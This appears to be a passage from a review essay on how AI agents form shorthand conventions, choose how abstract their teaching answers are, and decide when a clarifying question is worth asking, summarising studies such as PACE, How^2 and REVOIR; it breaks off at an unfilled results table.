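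Part of the reason is that the common pieces get names first. The remaining pieces are rarer, so naming them shortens fewer programs and gives the builder less practice. The value rule makes this worse as programs become shorter. A new name that replaces two reliable instructions improves a program's value by only about 1 per cent, so the architect will drop it if the builder misunderstands it more than about 1 per cent of the time.

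PACE adds one name in each of 20 cycles, so it could have at most 22 terms, including the two basic blocks. The limit of 30 messages therefore doesn't explain why growth stops. McCarthy and colleagues had to build in a penalty to keep the library from growing too large, but in PACE the difficulty of learning new names is enough to limit growth.

This is still a poor imitation of how people learn. The architect describes a scene 744,000 times (930 scenes × 40 passes × 20 cycles), while the human pairs developed their names in 12 trials. During training, the agents also receive the correct grid after every instruction, and the error signal passes back through the builder's network to the architect's. People can see that a partner has made a mistake, but they can't directly access what caused it.

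### Do agents need pressure to be brief?

All these architects have some reason to save words. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tests what happens without one, by having two neural networks develop a code from scratch. The speaker received one of 1,000 items and sent a message of up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to identify the item. Some items came up much more often than others, as words do in human languages. The networks were rewarded when the listener identified the item correctly, and there was no penalty for long messages.

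In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Nearly all the networks' messages instead approached the maximum length, and the longest ones referred to the most common items. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) calls this perhaps the most illustrative example of how machine-made languages have differed from human ones.

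Chaabouni and colleagues traced the problem to the listener. Untrained speakers showed no bias towards long messages, but untrained listeners could tell long messages apart more easily. Since long messages carried no penalty, the speaker learned to send them to suit the listener. When the researchers penalised the speaker for each symbol, common items received shorter messages. However, fewer pairs of networks learned to communicate successfully, and none did when the penalty was too strong.

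In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) found that only about 11 per cent of the symbols in the long messages affected the listener's answer, and that these came at the very end. They therefore penalized the "lazy" speaker for length only once the pair could communicate well, and made the "impatient" listener guess the item after every symbol, which rewarded the speaker for putting useful information first.

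The table gives average message lengths from these two papers, with common items counting for more. The networks in both papers used an alphabet of 40 symbols.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---:|
| Networks with no cost for length | 29.40 |
| Networks with a fixed cost for length | 7.22 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 3.78 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |

When only the listener was impatient, common items received shorter messages, but messages stayed long overall. Making only the speaker lazy didn't help at all, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The results probably differ because the two penalties worked differently. In Rita and colleagues' system, shortening the messages made the listener less accurate, which turned the penalty off, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues' penalty applied regardless of accuracy.

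These experiments show that successful agents don't automatically use short messages. The experiments provide less evidence about abstraction, because each message refers to one item, whatever its length, and agents can shorten their code without inventing a name for a larger unit.

PACE also suggests that a direct penalty for length may not be the only useful pressure towards shorter programs. Even if γ were 1, the architect would favour a shorter program whenever the builder sometimes made mistakes, because fewer instructions mean fewer opportunities for error. It is unclear how much this alone would shorten programs, because neither of the simpler versions that Thomas and colleagues compared with PACE tests it.

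### Do language models develop shorthand with a partner?

Language models learn from human text, including conversations in which people shorten their descriptions, so they might learn to do the same. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested this in five models that process both images and text: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA. Each model played a version of the tangram game in which it described four similar images six times each, with GPT-4 as the listener. All earlier exchanges stayed in the model's input.

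None of the models became more efficient without being prompted to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions in later rounds. The two open models' descriptions stayed the same length, mostly because these models repeated earlier descriptions, even ones that had not helped the listener.

Hua and Artzi then gave the models increasingly specific instructions. When advised to give only as much information as the listener needed, Claude wrote less, as did GPT-4 to a lesser extent. When explicitly told to shorten their descriptions, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did so, but they kept changing their words. People usually shorten a description by dropping words from it, so the listener recognises what is left. A model that switches from "the red chair" to "crimson seat" between rounds saves the listener little effort, even though its message is short. The three stronger models behaved much like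 people only when they were also told to reuse their earlier words and then stick to one phrase. These instructions suit this game but would be unsuitable for many other conversations.

The models did better as listeners. GPT-4 became more accurate as a human speaker's descriptions grew shorter, much as human listeners do. So a model may be able to follow a person's shorthand before it can develop its own.

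Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, tried to train the missing habit. They searched 2,000 television scripts for people or things that a character first describes at length and someone later mentions more briefly. From these they made two kinds of training example:

- At a later mention, the model should prefer the short phrase from the script to the original long one. There were 11,106 examples of this kind.
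- At the first mention, it should prefer the long phrase to the short one. There were 10,135 of these.

The second kind keeps the model from using shorthand before its partner can understand it, the mistake that ruined the greedy version of PACE. The researchers also taught the model to write a special marker before mentioning something again, to help it tell first mentions from later ones.

In one test, the trained models played a game with words instead of images. The speaker had to describe one of four everyday objects without using its name, as in the party game Taboo. The models shortened their messages by up to 26 per cent over the game, kept their wording more consistent, and helped the listener become more accurate. They also used shorter references when answering questions about public services from a document, although they had trained only on television dialogue.

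People showed the same trends in the word game, but the comparison is somewhat selective because the researchers excluded about a third of the 200 participants, who thought they had to change their descriptions every time. The remaining participants are a reasonable model of the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach, but a less reliable guide to how often people behave that way under these instructions.

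In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models without human examples by having them play image games with each other. When the trained models played with people, their messages became up to 41 per cent shorter over the game, while success rose by 15 per cent. People also responded faster to the model that formed conventions. Neither rewarding success alone nor penalising length alone produced this behaviour. This agrees with the earlier experiments on small networks, where agents with no penalty for length became long-winded and those with too high a penalty could not communicate.

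Hua and Artzi tested models that are now well out of date, so their results do not show how current models behave. These games also differ from the building task because the listener makes only one choice, as in the tangram experiment. None of these three studies tested whether a language model would name a sequence of actions that it had repeatedly asked a partner to carry out.

### What could a builder's questions add?

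PACE's builder never asks a question. If it doesn't recognise a message, it still has to predict a grid, and the architect learns from the result. Thomas and colleagues did not test whether asking questions would help, so any benefit is conjecture.

Questions could make it safer to introduce a name. If the builder could ask what the new message for the rotated H meant, the architect could list the blocks, and the pair would finish the scene correctly. A rare name might then stay in use, because an occasional question would do less harm than repeated mistakes. But the builder would need to recognize when a message was unfamiliar.

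An agent that asks what a term means would also have to remember the answer. PACE's builder learns through many small changes to its network, so hearing a definition once would probably make little difference the next time. A language model could look back at the definition in the conversation record, which makes it a more promising candidate for this kind of question. In the image and word games, however, the listener can only choose an item. The human matchers in the tangram experiment could ask for more description, and they did so mostly in the first round, when the pairs were working out what to call the figures.

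## At what level should a teacher answer?

When a learner asks "How do I make this?", a teacher can give specific steps or a more general explanation. For example, an architect explaining a new name to its builder can list the exact placements or describe the shape in a way that would also help with the next tower.

*How^2* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2025) compared four kinds of answer to such questions. The learner is a language model that plays Plancraft, a simulation of Minecraft's crafting screen. The screen has a three-by-three grid for arranging materials, an output slot where the finished item appears, and 36 inventory slots. The learner can move items between slots, smelt them in a furnace or declare the task impossible. Each task names one item to make and allows up to 30 steps.

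### Four ways to explain a glass bottle

Suppose the learner has sand in inventory slot I3 and asks how to craft a glass bottle. The grid's slots run from A1 at the top left to C3 at the bottom right. Each of the four simulated teachers gives a different type of answer.

| Teacher | Sample answer | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Executable | Smelt three items from I3 to I16. Move one from I16 to A1, one to A3 and one to B2. Move the result from the output slot to I1. | Nothing |
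| Partially executable | Smelt three sand to a free slot. Move glass to A1, A3 and B2. Move the result to a free slot. | Where the sand and glass are, and which slots are free |
| Partially executable, with subgoals | The same steps under two headings, "Smelt glass" and "Craft glass_bottle" | The same details |
| Non-executable | Smelt sand to get three pieces of glass, then arrange them in a small V shape. | Those details, and which grid slots form the V |

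A program with fixed templates writes the first three answers, using a planner that knows the recipe. A language model writes the fourth from the planner's solution, after the researchers remove the slot numbers.

These answers are abstract in two ways. "Craft glass_bottle" names several actions, so it is more abstract in the sense used so far. "Move glass to A1" covers only one action, just like "move from I16 to A1", but it applies wherever the glass is.

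Dagan and colleagues expected the executable answers to help most with the current task and least with later ones. They also expected subgoals to make answers easier to reuse.

The learner handles its questions as follows:

1. It searches its memory for the name of the item.
2. If it finds stored answers, it checks whether they are relevant to the current task and inventory.
3. If none is relevant, it asks the teacher.
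4. It rewrites the new answer in a more general form, for instance by replacing a slot number with "oak log", and stores it under the names of the item and related items.

The same language model does all of this, and its weights never change. Everything it learns is in the stored text.

### Success now and success later

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of 570 tasks. The first set had 347 different target items and the second only 107, so each item in the second set came up about five times, with a different inventory each time. Dagan and colleagues ran every combination three times. They also tested a smaller reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, on the second set.

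The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks in the second set that each model completed. "Fresh" means the teacher answered every question for the current inventory. "Stored" means the learner reused old answers without checking or rewriting them. "Full" means the learner followed all four steps above.

| Type of answer | Llama, fresh | Llama, stored | Llama, full | Qwen, fresh | Qwen, stored | Qwen, full |
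|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Executable | 58 | 32 | 50 | 43 | 31 | 45 |
| Partially executable | 53 | 41 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 44 |
| Partially executable, with subgoals | 56 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 41 | 47 |
| Non-executable | 51 | 41 | 53 | 48 | 41 | 49 |

Without a teacher, each model completed 21 per cent.

The evidence that executable answers are best for the current task is weak. They came first with Llama, but their lead over subgoals was not statistically significant (p = 0.106), and with Qwen they did worse than subgoals. The evidence that they transfer badly is much stronger. Llama's success rate fell by 26 percentage points when it reused executable answers and by 10 points when it reused subgoals.

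"Move from I16 to A1" is right only if I16 contains glass. In the next task, I16 may be empty or contain something else. In one failed run, the learner retrieved a plan for an oak boat that did not fit its task, made the wrong item, and could no longer make the right one.

More often, the learner gave up. With stored executable answers, Llama wrongly declared 42 per cent of tasks impossible, compared with 4 per cent when the answers were fresh. Some of this difference has nothing to do with the level of the answer, because a teacher who supplies a plan for the current inventory also reveals that the task is possible, which an old answer cannot do. Even with stored subgoals, Llama wrongly declared 31 per cent of tasks impossible.

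When the learner only checked relevance, its success with executable answers returned to 58 per cent, but it consulted the teacher in 89 per cent of tasks, so it reused very little. When it only rewrote the answers, success rose from 32 to 44 per cent and it consulted the teacher in 28 per cent of tasks. With both steps, success rates for the four types of answer were within four points of one another, and the learner consulted the teacher in just over half of the tasks. A learner that can generalise an answer for itself therefore depends less on the teacher's choice of level.

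When the learner had a memory, steps under subgoal headings did significantly better than the same steps without headings. But their advantage averaged about three points across both sets of tasks and all four versions of the memory, the same as with fresh answers, so the headings seem to make a plan easier to follow whether or not the learner reuses it. The significance tests appear to treat every attempt as independent, although attempts within a run share a memory, so the p-values may be too low.

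### Where an abstract answer fails

The averages don't show how much the results differed between easy and difficult tasks. Abstract, non-executable answers were as good as exact, executable ones only when the learner could easily fill in the missing details. With fresh answers in the second set, Llama completed 85 per cent of the easy tasks with either kind. On tasks of medium difficulty, it completed 75 per cent with executable answers and 60 per cent with non-executable ones, and on hard tasks it completed 16 and 7 per cent.

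In one case, the learner was trying to make a brown banner. The teacher described a pattern three slots wide and two high, whereas an executable answer would have named every slot. When the learner rewrote the teacher's answer, it failed to identify the six slots. As it filled the grid, a brown carpet appeared in the output slot, because the carpet's recipe is part of the banner's. The learner took the carpet, which ruined the attempt.

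The timing of the question also mattered. When Llama first asked for help after three or more actions, only the executable teacher did better than no teacher. The delay may not be the cause, since learners that ask late may already be struggling for other reasons. But a half-finished arrangement can make a general recipe harder to apply, while an executable answer starts from the current grid.

A learner that starts with much less knowledge than Llama may not benefit from a subgoal. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) describes a reinforcement learner that received hints from a language model. Hints about the next primitive action helped it, but subgoals such as picking up an object or opening something gave no apparent improvement over no hints.

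### Describing what the learner did

A teacher may also know what it wants but be unable to express it in terms of the learner's actions. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which such a teacher watches an attempt and describes what happened, without demonstrating the right actions or giving a score.

For instance, a person asks the learner to turn right and walk to the kitchen, but it ends up in the bedroom. The teacher describes this as "turn right, walk to the bedroom". The learner has failed its task, but it now has a correct example of a different instruction. It stores the description with the actions it took and trains itself to repeat those actions when given that instruction. Over many attempts, it can learn "walk to" from one description and "kitchen" from another, and combine them.

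The learner first has to do something worth describing. Nguyen and colleagues therefore mixed the learner's own attempts with plausible behaviour from a separate policy, such as moving through a house without collisions or loops. The learner made almost no progress without these examples.

The method was tested on two tasks. In the first, the learner followed written directions through photographs of real buildings. In the second, it changed the letters of a word by writing a regular expression, a compact code for finding and replacing text. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column shows how many teacher responses the learner needed to reach a success rate of 30 per cent in navigation or 85 per cent in word editing.

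| Task | Feedback | Success on new examples | Responses needed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Navigation | Correct actions | 32.0% | 45,000 |
| Navigation | Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 |
| Navigation | Scores (better of two versions) | 20.5% | Never reached |
| Editing words | Correct actions | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Editing words | Descriptions | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Editing words | Scores (both versions) | 0.0% | Never reached |

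For a teacher who can give both descriptions and demonstrations, descriptions save effort overall only if each takes less than about a ninth of the effort of a demonstration in navigation, or a fifth in word editing. The navigation ratio is very uncertain because the number of demonstrations varied widely between runs. A teacher who cannot write regular expressions cannot give demonstrations for word editing.

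The teachers in both tasks were models trained on human-written instructions. When an attempt was nearly right, the teacher returned one of the original human instructions, so the learner received the most reliable descriptions when it was already doing well.

A description can also fit the learner's output but not the rule that produced it. If the learner's code turns "embolden" into "emboldec", it may have replaced every *n* with *c*, or just the last letter. The teacher sees only the words, so it needs more examples to tell which. If the same code turns "now" into "cow", the rule must be about the letter *n*.

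Nguyen and colleagues also prove a result that shows how much detail a description needs. It applies to tasks with a single action and a teacher whose descriptions match the way people phrase requests. After *t* rounds of training, the gap between the mix of actions that the learner has tried, averaged over the rounds, and the mix that people's requests call for is at most

(1/σ) × √(2 ln *A* / *t*)

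where *A* is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish between them. If σ is half as large, the learner needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. If the teacher described every action as "you moved", σ would be zero, and there would be no guarantee at all. A teacher can therefore leave out the learner's exact controls, but not the differences that matter to the request.

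### Telling or showing as tasks grow

Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration in pairs of small neural networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is given the number of points each colour and shape is worth. Red might be worth 6 points and a circle −3, which makes a red circle worth 3. The student then has to pick the most valuable of three objects, but the teacher is not told which three.

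One group of teachers could send ten symbols that had no meaning before training, and the other could show the student two examples of a correct choice. Yu and colleagues increased the difficulty from three colours and three shapes to six of each, then tested the teacher-student pairs on sets of values they had not seen in training.

Students who saw demonstrations did better in games with three colours and three shapes, but students who received messages did better when there were four or more of each. Two demonstrations can show at most six objects, which is most of the nine in the smallest game but only a sixth of the 36 in the largest. A message such as "red is good" applies to every red object.

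In the smallest game, though, demonstration may have won because the language pairs had too few examples to learn a general code, not because the task was simple. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 sets of values, so the pairs trained on about 29. The language pairs did well on those and worse on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised the training sets. Four of each allow 576 sets, so the harder game also gave the networks much more varied practice.

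Yu and colleagues also reduced the share of possible values that the pairs saw in training from 70 per cent to 5 per cent, to represent a less competent teacher. But teacher and student trained together on the same data, so the student also had less varied practice. At 5 per cent, the student did no better than chance with demonstrations, while messages still helped. In the run the researchers examined, the language teacher used only two different messages, so each must have conveyed something broad about which features were good. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

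Evidence from human teachers is more mixed. According to *Show or Tell?* (2020), demonstration is robust but not very specific, while language is more precise when it works but depends on what teacher and learner can both see. Many teachers using chat named the most valuable objects ("pink circles") immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

### The same demonstration with and without subgoals

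A recorded demonstration can be described at a higher level than primitive actions. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, recordings of someone editing a Google Slides presentation. One version was a flat list of clicks and keystrokes. Another grouped the same actions under subgoals, so that seven actions became "Select title element", "Apply bold formatting" and "Set font size". The model acted through Google's programming interface, so it had to translate the recorded actions rather than repeat them.

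The researchers used 43 loosely worded tasks, such as "make this slide look more professional", and 42 precisely worded ones. The model attempted each task three times in each condition and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

| Demonstration | Loosely worded tasks passed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 33 of 43 | 76.7% |
| Flat list | 37 of 43 | 86.0% |
| Subgoals | 39 of 43 | 90.7% |

Subgoals gave a statistically significant improvement over no demonstration (p = 0.031), while a flat list did not (p = 0.289). These results don't show that subgoals were significantly better than a flat list, because the difference of 4.7 percentage points between them comes from two tasks. If the format made no difference, two such tasks would both favour the same format half the time. Counting every attempt separately, the model succeeded 113 times out of 129 with subgoals and 110 times with the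 flat list.

The model had also passed both of those tasks without any demonstration. In one, it had to make a title and subtitle consistent, and the flat list apparently led it to confuse the steps for the title with those for the subtitle. Subgoals prevented most of the harm the flat list had caused. With either format, the model passed the same six tasks that it failed without a demonstration.

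The model passed between 85.7 and 88.1 per cent of the precisely worded tasks in every condition, so neither format helped. In two of these tasks, every kind of demonstration made the model fail because the recording contained coordinates or colours that did not match the request. Grouping the steps could not correct those details, just as a heading would not correct a wrong slot number in Plancraft.

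### What the right level depends on

An answer that the learner will use only once can be as specific as the teacher likes. The Llama results give a rough estimate of when a more general answer works better. If the learner relies on a stored answer, without checking or rewriting it, in a share *r* of tasks, average success is about 58 − 26*r* per cent with executable answers, 56 − 10*r* with subgoals and 51 − 10*r* with non-executable answers. Subgoals therefore overtake executable answers when *r* exceeds about 12.5 per cent, and non-executable answers overtake them at about 44 per cent. The true thresholds are probably lower, because the learner still asked for fresh answers in about a quarter of the tasks in the "stored" condition.

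People seem to take reuse into account when they teach. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people made necklaces to teach a learner patterns that could be combined into new ones. The participants' necklaces were simpler than randomly selected necklaces containing the same patterns. Simple examples leave fewer other patterns for the learner to infer, and this simplicity was beneficial in a second experiment with 295 people.

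The learner's skill limits how general a useful answer can be. A teacher could name the subgoals first and give exact moves only for those the learner cannot carry out, much as Le and colleagues' teacher corrected moves only where a subgoal failed. Dagan and colleagues did not test this mixture, because each of their teachers gave only one type of answer. CEIL's adaptive teachers instead matched their answers to the learner's level or past success.

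The teacher's knowledge matters because a more exact answer has more details to get wrong. Dagan and colleagues first tried using a language model for all four teachers. A second check by a language model found that 95 per cent of the non-executable answers and 93 per cent of those with subgoals agreed with the planner, compared with 82 per cent of the executable answers and 67 per cent of the partially executable ones. They then used templates for the first three types, so the main results come from teachers that hardly ever make mistakes.

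Imperfect subgoals can still help a learner that has time to practise. In *SCOPE* (2025), a crafting agent trained with subgoals from a language model. The subgoals were hard to interpret, but replacing them with carefully designed ones raised the success rate by only 2 per cent. A teacher who is unsure of the details may therefore do better to give an approximate subgoal than a precise list of moves, if the learner can work out the moves itself.

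## When is a question worth its cost, and which question should be asked?

Even a well-chosen answer takes the teacher's time, so a learner should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that time. CEIL's learner weighs the teacher's effort over a whole course of lessons, but it always knows which task its teacher wants, whereas an assistant given a vague request often doesn't. The assistant can act on its best guess or choose a question to ask first. Some researchers have the assistant estimate what each question would be worth before asking it. Others train the assistant on simulated conversations to ask at better times.

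### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Suppose a user asks a household robot for dinner. In this invented example, the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants pork and a 40 per cent chance that the user wants beef. The right meal earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. The robot also has two pans. It thinks the user is equally likely to name either one if asked, but either pan will do. Each question subtracts 1 point.

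One way to choose a question is by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for comparing experiments. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possibilities and *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely pans give an entropy of 1 bit, while the two meals give 0.97 bits because the robot already leans towards pork. An answer removes all the uncertainty about its subject, so a robot that maximises information gain asks about the pan.

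The value of information is the expected gain in task reward from learning an answer before acting. Decision theorists developed it in the 1960s. For a question *q*, it is

VoI(*q*) = E[best expected reward after the answer] − best expected reward now

| Choice | Uncertainty removed | Expected reward from the meal | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cook pork at once | 0 bits | 6 | 0 | 6 |
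| Ask about the pan, then cook pork | 1 bit | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Ask about the meal, then cook it | 0.97 bits | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The pan question has a value of zero because neither answer would improve the dinner. The meal question has a value of 4 and costs 1.

The robot should stop asking about the meal once it is more than 90 per cent sure, because an answer would then add less than 1 point on average. That limit depends on how much the right meal is worth. If it were worth only 2 points, an answer would add 0.8 points on average, and the robot should guess even though it is just as uncertain as before.

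A rule based only on uncertainty can't make this distinction. Testoni and Fernández's drawing agent asks about an object's size, for example, when its entropy over the possible sizes exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call such thresholds brittle because designers have to tune them for each task. They tested a value-of-information rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for asking was high.

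### Assistance games

An assistance game is a formal model of an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. The user and the assistant share a reward, but only the user knows what it depends on, so the assistant has to learn this from what the user says and does.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt this model to conversation. The shared reward is

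*R* = *G*(*s*, θ) − *C*

where θ is the user's intent, *G* is how well the final state *s* satisfies it, and *C* is the cost to the user of reading questions, writing replies or receiving the wrong result. The user makes a request that doesn't fully reveal θ. The two then take turns, and the assistant can either ask or act.

In one version of the game, the assistant's first attempt is final, while in the other the user can accept or correct it. Most earlier work on clarification assumed that the first attempt was final, which makes guessing look riskier than it is in ordinary conversation.

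Because the assistant shares the user's reward, it has reason both to ask questions and to keep them few. If the model of how users respond is fixed, choosing what to ask is a problem of planning under uncertainty. An exact solution would have to consider every possible conversation, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the assistant look only one exchange ahead.

### How REVOIR decides

They call their method REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). It needs no training, because a language model does all the estimating while the conversation is going on. When the task is to answer an ambiguous question, each turn proceeds as follows:

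1. The model writes five guesses at what the user means and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation so far. Dividing each rating by their sum gives the guesses' weights.
2. It drafts an answer and scores it against each guess. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For every question and every guess, it writes the reply that a user with that intent would give, updates its weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average over the guesses, minus the costs of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
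4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the assistant asks it and starts again with the real reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

Each turn can therefore involve 25 imagined replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider this computation a small burden compared with taking up the user's time.

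They also prove that an answer can't lower the expected reward, before costs, if the assistant's beliefs are sound and it always picks the best of the same set of actions. The reason is that it could always ignore the answer. An assistant that would act the same way whatever the user replied gains nothing by asking. (What Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call the value of information is the whole expected reward after the answer, such as the 10 points for the meal question. Subtracting the value of acting now gives the quantity defined earlier.)

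### When the user can correct a mistake

If the user can correct the assistant, a wrong attempt also provides information. REVOIR adds the expected reward from a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight it gives its leading guess.

In the dinner example, that chance is 40 per cent. Suppose the robot cooks pork, and a user who wanted beef says so and gets beef instead. If the mistake costs *c* points in wasted time and food, acting at once is worth

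6 + 0.4 × (10 − *c*) = 10 − 0.4*c*

Asking first is still worth 9 points, so the robot should start cooking if a mistake loses less than 2.5 points. Putting pork in the pan probably loses more than that. A wrong first draft of an email may lose much less, and a user might rather correct the draft than answer questions about it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested both versions on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One example is "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", which is ambiguous because the story has been filmed several times. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, and a language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B. The last two method rows have the same word limits, which are explained below.

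| Method | Questions (attempt is final) | Score | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR's procedure with information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |

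A model that had the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619, so there was limited room for improvement.

When the attempt was final, REVOIR and its information-gain version asked almost the same number of questions, and REVOIR scored 0.011 higher, a small difference on a test set of 380 examples. The contrast was clearer when longer messages were allowed. The information-gain version then asked up to nine questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR levelled off at between five and six questions, with a score of 0.553. The extra questions presumably resembled the one about the pan. ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR in the table, but needed about twice as many exchanges with the user.

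REVOIR asked half as many questions when the user could correct it, but at these word limits the corrections slightly outnumbered the questions it avoided. With the longest messages, the total number of exchanges fell from 5.57 to 3.85. The other methods asked more questions when the user could correct them.

### Thinking longer did not lead to more questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons before it replies can work out for itself when to ask. They ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that these models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the request.

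When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered without asking a question and used more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. Covering several interpretations was a good strategy because the grading rules didn't penalise length as long as an answer stayed on topic. It would work less well for a robot, which can't easily cook both of the dinners a user might have meant.

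### Two questions before breakfast

ADAPT, the second test, is closer to the tasks in the earlier sections. An assistant in a text simulation with more than 230 objects prepares a breakfast, such as an omelette, for a user with hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk". The score is the percentage of relevant preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. REVOIR asked all its questions before cooking, whereas the other methods could also ask while cooking.

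All the methods in the table used Llama 3.1 70B. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from the paper that introduced ADAPT.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
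| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It reached those scores only when its prompt included other users' preference profiles and, for "familiar" users, the user's own. The scores for new users and the scores without any profiles are therefore fairer tests, and REVOIR still did better than the fine-tuned model in both.

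The value-of-information rule explains only part of this success. REVOIR achieved it when it kept a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. When it compared six complete profiles, without examples, it satisfied between 33 and 36 per cent of preferences, about the same as ReAct did with a similar number of questions. Listing possible preferences for the whole meal may also have helped the model plan a better breakfast, regardless of what the user replied. Testing a version that made the list but asked no questions would measure this effect.

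The cost of asking was only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, too low to explain why REVOIR stopped after two questions. A question expected to raise satisfaction by a tenth of a percentage point would have been worth asking. REVOIR evidently estimated that a third question would add even less, although it still scored well below the model with access to the preferences. It may have stopped partly because it looked only one question ahead.

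### Why not copy the questions people ask?

REVOIR has to simulate many conversations each time it makes a decision. Training could instead teach the model when to ask, but that requires examples, and human conversations are a poor source of them.

Testoni and Fernández studied a game in which one person tells another how to recreate a picture from clip art. In 2,274 opening instructions, the first player mentioned an object without giving its size. The second player asked a clarification question in 23 per cent of these cases, and 27 per cent of those questions were about size, so players asked for the missing size about 6 per cent of the time. Some may have guessed, and others may have expected to hear the size later. A program trained to predict when people would ask reached an average precision of only 0.35, where 1 is perfect.

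Language models are typically trained on annotators' choices between two replies, but a clarifying question can look unhelpful beside a confident answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore compare replies by their outcomes. They simulate the user's response to a clarifying question and favour the question if the model's next answer is right. Models trained on these "double-turn" preferences answered questions better than models trained on single-turn ones, and they became more selective about when to ask.

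### Stating the price of a question

The best way to deal with ambiguity also depends on the situation. A driver listening to an assistant may prefer a short question to a long list of possibilities, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to adapt to such differences by telling it the costs at the start of each conversation.

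Their assistant can answer with its best guess, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. For example, if someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, it can guess the men's team, give numbers for both teams, or ask which one the user means. Its reward is

*R* = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the user's final answer shares with the correct one. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20 and β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. If a question raises the expected accuracy by 10 points, the assistant should ask it when α is 2 but not when α is 20.

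Two copies of Gemma 2 9B played the user and the assistant, and generated 192 conversations per query, with different costs. A single conversation can score well through a lucky guess, so the researchers first found the sequence of actions, such as "ask, then answer", with the highest average reward over all the meanings of the query. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process twice with the improved assistant.

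The table gives results for ambiguous queries from AmbigQA (general-knowledge questions) and PACIFIC (questions about financial documents). The scores are averages over all cost settings.

| Method | AmbigQA accuracy | Reward | Asked | PACIFIC accuracy | Reward | Asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
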